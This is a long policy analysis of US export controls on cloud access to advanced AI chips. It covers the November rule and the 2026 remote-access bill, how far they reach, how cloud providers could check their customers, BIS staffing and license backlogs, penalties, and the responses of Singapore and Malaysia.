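For recommender systems, renting chips is again easier than buying them, because the exception covers only section 744.24. A Chinese retailer still needs a license to have H100s delivered to its own data center, even if it will use them only to recommend products.

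The 2026 bill contains no such exception. To restrict the retailer, the Secretary would have to determine that its use of the chips could pose a serious risk. That would be awkward, because BIS has said that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. It would still be possible, since BIS did not say that they pose no threat, and the bill requires only that the use "could" be dangerous.

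### Chip-design software in the cloud

Engineers use specialized software to lay out the billions of transistors on an advanced chip and check that the design works. Since 2022, BIS has controlled software for designing chips with one of the newest transistor structures, so a Chinese chip designer needs a license to receive a copy.

BIS, however, has not treated using the software on an American company's server as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds the condition that users abroad receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The engineer uploads a circuit, the program tests or improves it, and the engineer downloads the result. If the provider sends the engineer a license key to unlock the program, the arrangement no longer meets that condition.

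The November rule makes little difference to this service. Section 744.24 covers some software and technology related to AI chips, but its threshold is based on the chips' computing power, so a design program that runs on ordinary processors doesn't count toward it.

The bill would change the law much more here, because BIS could require a license to use the program online even if no one downloads anything. This is one of the clearest examples of the bill's new authority, and it does not depend on what counts as using a chip.

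### Querying a hosted model

When a user in China asks an American chatbot a question, a chip computes the answer, and the user receives only that answer. The bill does not define "access", so it is unclear whether the user has accessed the chip.

Under a narrow reading, people have access to a chip only if they can control what it does, for instance by logging in to a server and running their own programs. Someone who asks a chatbot a question would not have access, because the company that runs the chatbot controls the chip. This reading is probably closer to what most people mean by access. BIS would also not have to regulate people abroad just because they use a website that runs on an advanced chip.

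On the broad reading, a person who sends a question to an AI model has access to the chip that runs it, because the question makes the chip do work. The bill does not require the user to choose the chip, control it or know what it is. It lists "a cloud computing service" as one way to reach an item, and the Secretary's determination concerns "the use of the item", which could include using it to answer questions. A Chinese company that sends an American model millions of questions a day gets some of the benefit it would get from renting chips to run a model itself.

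The examples in both the earlier 2024 bill and the parallel Senate version concern training AI models rather than running them. Latham & Watkins report that the Senate version refers to training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. These examples suggest that Congress was thinking mainly about training, but the Senate version introduces them as things remote access "includes", so they do not clearly exclude anything else.

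BIS may not have to decide whether the user has accessed the chip, because the user also operates the software that runs the model, much as the engineer remotely operates the chip-design program. If using hosted software counts as access to it, BIS could regulate queries on that basis. A provider could reply that its customers receive a service in this case too, but BIS's 2014 advisory opinion described customers of hosted software as using the software.

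Officials might want the power to regulate access to hosted models because a rule on such access could cover distillation. A Chinese developer can distill an American model without renting chips from the company that made it, so restrictions on chip rentals do not cover the practice.

The November rule does not cover ordinary queries, because one person's questions use almost no computing power. Consider a model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, or piece of a word. That takes about 200 billion operations. At the threshold, chips working in 8-bit numbers have a peak speed of:

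12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion operations per second

If they achieve 20% of that speed, they can produce about 1.5 million tokens a second. At 500 tokens per answer, this comes to 3,000 answers a second, or roughly 260 million a day.

A large Chinese internet company could need that many answers for its own customers. If an American model running in a Malaysian data center supplied those answers, the data center might be giving the company "indirect access" to more than the threshold amount. BIS's preamble mentions running advanced models as well as training them, which supports counting such a customer. But the preamble's examples and explanations are about access to computing power, and BIS has not said how to measure the access of a customer that buys answers.

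### What none of them reaches

**Smuggled chips.** Exporting these chips to China was already illegal, and the EAR also prohibit knowingly using an illegally exported item. The bill's definition could also cover an engineer in Beijing who logs in to smuggled H100s in Inner Mongolia. But a license requirement for remote access relies mainly on the data center's operator, who in this case has already chosen to ignore US law. The bill would let BIS charge another violation but would not give it a new way to switch off the chips.

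Chinese-made chips are harder to classify. Some, like Huawei's Ascend processors, may be subject to the EAR even in China. A chip with no American content, made without American technology, is outside the EAR unless someone brings it to the United States. The difference matters little for Chinese companies that use Chinese-made chips at home, and restricting rentals gives them more reason to buy those chips.

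The measures also would not keep published model weights from Chinese developers. The EAR generally exclude published software and technology, and even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered only closed models, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). A Chinese company can download an open American model and run or modify it on its own hardware. If it instead rents more than 757 H100s in Malaysia for this work, the November rule applies to the chips, whatever model they run.

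The measures also leave out Americans who want to do something dangerous. Suppose a US citizen in Texas rents 5,000 H100s to build a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Neither the bill nor the rule would apply, because the citizen is not a foreign person and has no headquarters in a covered country. The existing controls on US persons' activities, listed in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, would apply only if the work were connected to particular weapons or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. Selling the model to a foreign intelligence agency could therefore require a license, but using it to steal from American banks would fall under ordinary criminal law, which usually applies only once someone plans or attempts the crime.

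That gap follows from the purpose of export controls, which is to keep things from foreigners, but it weakens one argument for the bill. Supporters describe models that could help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and those models would be just as dangerous if an American trained them.

### Is the bill too broad?

Critics worry that the bill would let BIS regulate ordinary cloud services. For example, a French hospital might keep its patient database on a server in Virginia. The hospital is a foreign person, its staff purposely connect over a network, and the server is an item in the United States. This meets every part of the definition except the Secretary's determination that the use could pose a serious risk.

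On the wording of the bill, then, the critics are right. These are the main limits and who sets them:

| Limit on the power | Set by statute? | Left to the Secretary or BIS? |
|---|---|---|
| User must be a foreign person | Yes | No |
| User must connect by network from another place | Yes | No |
| Item must be under US jurisdiction | Yes | Partly, since BIS defines much of that jurisdiction |
| Use could pose a serious risk | A determination is required | The Secretary decides what qualifies |
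| Countries or companies covered | No | Yes |
| Types of chips or software | No | Yes |
| Minimum amount of computing power | No | Yes |
| Exceptions for hosted models or recommender systems | No | Yes |

The first three limits exclude Americans and people working on site from the law's reach. They exclude hardly any ordinary foreign customers of American cloud companies, so the French hospital depends on BIS's judgment for protection.

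ECRA's statement of policy is supposed to guide that judgment. Besides the limits on necessity and economic harm, it calls for national security controls to focus on "core technologies" and other items that could pose a serious threat. It also calls for the government to keep evaluating how its controls affect American competitiveness. A license requirement for hospital databases would be hard to reconcile with any of these provisions.

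The bill adapts only part of the statement to remote access. It leaves unchanged the paragraph that warns about unilateral export controls on widely available items and the one that requires the export control system to be transparent and predictable. BIS could argue that these two paragraphs do not apply when nothing is exported. The argument would matter most for ordinary computing, which customers can easily rent from companies outside the United States.

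Even the paragraphs that clearly apply are difficult to enforce in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from most judicial review. Those paragraphs did not stop BIS from issuing the AI Diffusion Rule. Protests from industry and allied governments did more to restrain BIS, and the next administration abandoned the rule four months later. Political pressure does limit BIS, but a hospital signing a five-year contract cannot rely on it as it could on a limit in the statute.

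The AI Diffusion Rule also shows that BIS tends to write exceptions even into its broadest rules. Faegre Drinker describes one for small orders, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. An order for a few servers would have been well below the limit.

Existing exceptions for exports would not necessarily carry over to remote access. Since 2016, storing unclassified technical data on a foreign server has not counted as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption that meets an approved standard and does not intentionally store the data in a D:5 country. According to Latham & Watkins, this lets a company back up its email abroad without first checking every message for controlled information. BIS would have to decide whether a similar exception should apply when a foreign employee uses the company's servers.

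Some of the burden would fall on cloud customers before BIS wrote any rule. Latham & Watkins advises them to consider what they would do if they lost access while waiting for a license, and to add protections to new contracts. This is sensible advice for a Chinese AI developer, but most other customers would be preparing for a restriction that BIS is unlikely to impose.

Congress could narrow the bill in several ways, each with a different drawback. Limiting it to advanced AI chips would exempt the hospital but also chip-design software. Replacing "foreign person" with the headquarters test would exempt the hospital and cover the Delaware subsidiary, but it would also exempt the Emirati company and the start-up that moved to Singapore. Setting a minimum amount of computing power would exempt nearly all ordinary customers, as long as Congress also decided how to count the computing power of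 a developer that rents from several providers at once.

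## Whether cloud providers and BIS could enforce the controls

BIS could probably enforce the November rule against most large data centers, because they need more American chips and can identify the few customers that rent on that scale. It would have much more trouble with Chinese companies that use other companies to hide their identity, and with operators that would rather not check who their customers are. BIS is also slow to process licenses, and the 2026 bill would add to its work without adding funding.

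### Who has to know what

Suppose a newly formed Singapore company asks to rent all 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian data center. A Chinese developer secretly controls the company and will use the chips. The rental is above the threshold, so whether it needs a license depends on who controls the customer and what the data center's operator knows.

If the data center is still ordering the chips, the seller has to consider the same question. It knows how many chips it is shipping but has to ask the data center who will rent them. If the answer is believable, the seller has not broken the rule, even if the data center later takes a Chinese tenant.

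Once the chips are in Malaysia, the data center's operator has to decide whether it needs a license. Its billing records show how many chips each customer uses, so the main thing it can get wrong is who the customer is. If the Singapore company deceives it completely, the operator lacks the required knowledge and has not broken the rule. BIS could then pursue the developer, because ECRA separately prohibits acting with intent to evade the controls. But the developer is in China, where BIS has little chance of collecting a fine.

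### Knowledge and negligence

A company can break the rule without being certain who its customer is, because the EAR's knowledge standard includes awareness of a high probability. BIS's general guidance lets an exporter accept what a customer says if nothing looks wrong, but the exporter has to look into any "red flags" and cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask. BIS's May 2025 guidance on AI chips gives examples of red flags, such as a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips it ordered. In the Malaysian case, a company formed last month that wants $17.5 million of computing a year should prompt questions.

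The November rule requires due diligence even without a red flag. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule does not define that duty, so data center operators cannot tell from it how much checking is enough.

The 2026 bill goes further by including negligent access in its definition. A company can be negligent without suspecting anything, so if this standard applies to providers, it would produce different results from the EAR's knowledge standard in some cases.

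| What the data center did | Knowledge under the EAR? | Negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Heard from the customer that a Shanghai developer would use the chips | Yes | Yes |
| Noticed several red flags and chose not to ask | Probably | Yes |
| Never asked who owned the customer, although most providers would have | Probably not | Probably |
| Checked the owners and payments but accepted a skillful forgery | No | No |

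The bill could matter most in the third row. Section 744.24 applies only to companies with knowledge, so BIS would struggle to show that a careless data center needed a license. The bill would let BIS write a rule that covers careless providers but spares careful ones that were deceived.

Such a rule would give providers a strong reason to check customers, but some might also turn away lawful ones. Refusing a Singapore start-up with Chinese founders is cheaper than investigating it, and the provider risks no penalty for being too cautious.

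### What a provider can check

At sign-up, a provider can ask for a company's registration papers and the names of its owners, then compare them with public registries. It can see which bank account pays the bills and whether the payer is the company that signed the contract. During the rental, it can see how many chips the customer uses and which internet addresses its engineers log in from. Power use and network traffic can also suggest whether a cluster is training a large model, without the provider reading the customer's data.

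These checks are manageable because the rentals are so large. A customer that exceeds the threshold on its own spends millions of dollars a year, so it will normally negotiate a contract instead of signing up with a credit card. Even a data center with 100,000 H100s has room for only 131 customers of that size, far fewer than a bank has to check.

The list becomes much longer if BIS counts all Chinese customers in a data center together. Then 95 customers each renting one server with eight H100s would exceed the threshold, and the data center's operator would have to check small accounts as carefully as large ones.

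Company registries may not expose shell companies. They list the directors and shareholders on record, who may be acting for someone else, and may not show where the people who run the company work, which the headquarters test depends on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) notes that smugglers have often moved AI chips to China through shell companies and intermediaries in places with limited enforcement capacity. A renter could use the same kind of company without having to move any hardware.

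Resellers cause a different problem, because the data center may have accurate information about the reseller but none about the people who use the chips. A reseller has a commercial reason to keep its customer list private, since the data center could approach those customers itself. The data center can require customers' names and the right to audit them in its contract with the reseller, and it has good reason to, because the November rule covers indirect access. But each additional reseller makes the information less reliable, and the data center has no contract with anyone beyond the first.

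When a customer splits its rentals among several independent providers, each provider can miss the total even if it checks its own account perfectly. BIS could add up the chips only if every provider reported its customers. Stan notes that companies headquartered in the United States must file monthly reports to keep their exemption from the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries. Those reports would help BIS detect split rentals only if they identified the users as well as the chips.

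### Whether providers have a duty to identify customers

The bill the U.S. House passed in January 2026 does not require cloud providers to identify their customers. BIS would have to create that requirement itself, as it has for Chinese buyers of H200-class chips. A general requirement would also cover providers that are not applying for a license.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came closer to a general duty. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify the customer's owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models.

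The proposal had not become a final rule by the end of 2025, and FDD Action was still asking for identity checks in June 2026. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order on AI removed one basis for requiring reports on AI training. The identity checks also rest on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, so the department could finalize them separately. But the proposal would not cover the Malaysian data center, which rents out its own chips rather than reselling an American service.

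### BIS's staff and license backlog

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, between 2024 and early 2026, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. That implies its staff fell from about 530 to about 430. The unit that writes rules and reviews licenses lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers. BIS planned to add 100 people by July 2026, which would have restored its total size, but most of its new funding was for enforcement staff.

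Licensing has slowed too. Most of the figures below come from a July 2026 letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The number of applications for fiscal 2023 comes from the Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to process a license | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) |
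| License applications processed | Nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | 30,500 (fiscal 2025) |
| New Entity List entries | 465 (2023) | None from October 10, 2025 to late July 2026 |

A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that the number of processed licenses had dropped partly because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The shutdown began on October 1, 2025, the day after fiscal 2025 ended, so it cannot have reduced that year's total. The fall in applications could explain much of the drop. Neither explains why the average processing time reported by BIS rose so much.

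Bloomberg's sources also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The person familiar with BIS said that tighter control by the administration had not caused a backlog.

These delays affect data centers that already serve large Chinese customers and must have a license by February 17, 2027. At the 2025 average of 62 days, an operator would have to apply by December 17, 2026 to get an answer in time. Chip companies reported a longer average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, and at that pace the deadline to apply would have been December 3. The November rule will also bring BIS more applications, because many shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries now need a license.

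Exporters are also asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for more help. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* lists 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters, 4,755 more than the year before. A Government Accountability Office audit found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The auditors also thought BIS could improve license reviews by sharing more information with the Defense, Energy and State departments.

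### What more money would buy

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal 2026 and asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers and 40 more officers abroad. The 1,077 positions that Mondaq describes as additional are more likely the size of the whole bureau, since these four increases add up to only 425. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the same number without calling the positions additional.

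BIS had 12 officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25 in 2026 and reports that the new budget would raise it to more than 65. These officers check all kinds of American goods, from aircraft parts to chipmaking tools, so few can specialize in data centers.

More inspectors would help less with rentals than with smuggling. An officer who visits a warehouse can discover that a shipment of chips has disappeared. In the Malaysian data center, the officer would find all thousand H100s in place. To discover that the Chinese developer was renting them, BIS would need the contracts, billing records and login history. The agency can make access to those records a license condition, but a company that never applied for a license could refuse.

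The budget request also does little about licensing delays. *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the request does not mention the license backlog or better guidance for businesses. Delays matter for a rule that depends on licensing because a data center can lose its customer while waiting, even if BIS eventually approves the license.

The 2026 bill provides no funding. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024) estimated that the 2024 bill would cost BIS $8 million through 2029, if Congress provided the money. The yearly cost would be less than 1% of BIS's current annual budget. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the Chip Security Act, the pending bill on tracking exported chips, would require $12 million and ten staff through 2031. At a similar cost per person, $8 million would pay for six or seven people. They could write a rule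 and handle a modest number of cases, but they could not examine the customers of every cloud provider that uses American chips.

### Fines, prison and export bans

If BIS does learn that the Malaysian data center knowingly rented the chips to the Chinese developer without a license, it can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. The law also sets a fixed alternative, about $374,000 in 2025 after inflation adjustments, but the maximum is whichever amount is greater, and for a rental this large that is twice the transaction value. A willful violation can also bring a criminal fine and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can revoke export licenses and ban a violator from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

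BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, according to *More Guards, No Guides*, which expects totals like this to become normal. That may be optimistic, because nearly all of the money came from one case. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

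Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House members in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). That is plausible for cases against large American companies, which have assets in the United States and need to keep exporting, but a Malaysian data center with no American property could ignore a fine.

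Criminal charges are also harder to pursue abroad, because countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime under their own law too. Renting computers to a Chinese company is an ordinary business in Malaysia, but forging documents to hide the customer might be a crime there.

### Pressure on foreign operators

BIS's main leverage over a foreign data center is that the data center will want more chips. Shipments to Malaysia now need a license, so BIS can ask about an operator's existing customers each time the operator expands or replaces its hardware, and it can refuse the license without proving a violation. BIS has fewer occasions to ask in India, where the new destination-based license requirement does not apply.

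Pressure can also come from an operator's business partners. The EAR prohibit anyone from financing or servicing an item they know was part of a violation. If BIS announced that a data center had illegally transferred its chips, a lender or repair company that kept financing or servicing them would risk a penalty too, and a lender with business in New York has more to lose from a penalty than the data center does.

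Putting an operator on the Entity List is more severe, because it can cut the operator off from American servers, spare parts and software as well as chips. But BIS has used the list so little lately that operators may doubt the threat. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that BIS held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

A listed operator can also try to order through a sister company. BIS's 2025 ownership rule would have covered many such companies automatically, but BIS suspended it through November 9, 2026, according to International Trade Insights (2025). Without that rule, BIS has to find and list each company separately.

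The November rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Even a government with no interest in American chip policy may want to protect its exports to the United States, which gives it a reason to investigate companies that BIS cannot easily reach.

Carrying out these threats would also hurt the United States. Tighter chip controls on Malaysia could hurt American cloud companies that operate there, unless BIS kept their exemption. Import restrictions would raise costs for American buyers of Malaysian electronics. BIS is therefore more likely to get cooperation by threatening a country than by punishing it.

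### How Singapore, Malaysia and operators have responded

Singapore responded within hours of the announcement. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies. They were also discussing the measure's scope and implementation with American officials, and exploring how to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies". That last goal reflects a commercial worry, because American cloud providers in Singapore are exempt from the new destination license but their local competitors are not.

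The ministries added that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' export controls. That statement does not commit Singapore to enforcing the American rule. Singapore's own investigation concerns possible false declarations in server purchases. Such declarations can break Singapore law wherever the servers end up, but a local data center that openly rents chips to a Chinese company has not made one.

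Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry accused the US Justice Department and the FBI of doing little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Super Micro. BIS may need Singapore's police to obtain contracts and company records, so such disputes could slow its cases.

On November 24, Malaysia advised its data centers not to serve seven companies on the US blacklist. The advice is easy to follow because an operator only has to check names. But section 744.24 covers any company headquartered in China, so an operator could follow Malaysia's advice and still need a US license. Malaysia has also required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, which helps against smuggling but does not affect chips that stay in the country.

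Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian engineering company that works on data centers, fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17 as investors reacted to the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The fall suggests that investors expected the rule to reduce construction, but does not show whether they expected operators to lose Chinese customers, American chips or both.

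Some operators are already looking for American tenants, and Nvidia's limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business gives them another reason to. Nvidia can enforce that limit more easily than BIS can enforce the rule, because Nvidia decides who receives its chips and can turn away a buyer on suspicion, without proving what the buyer knew.
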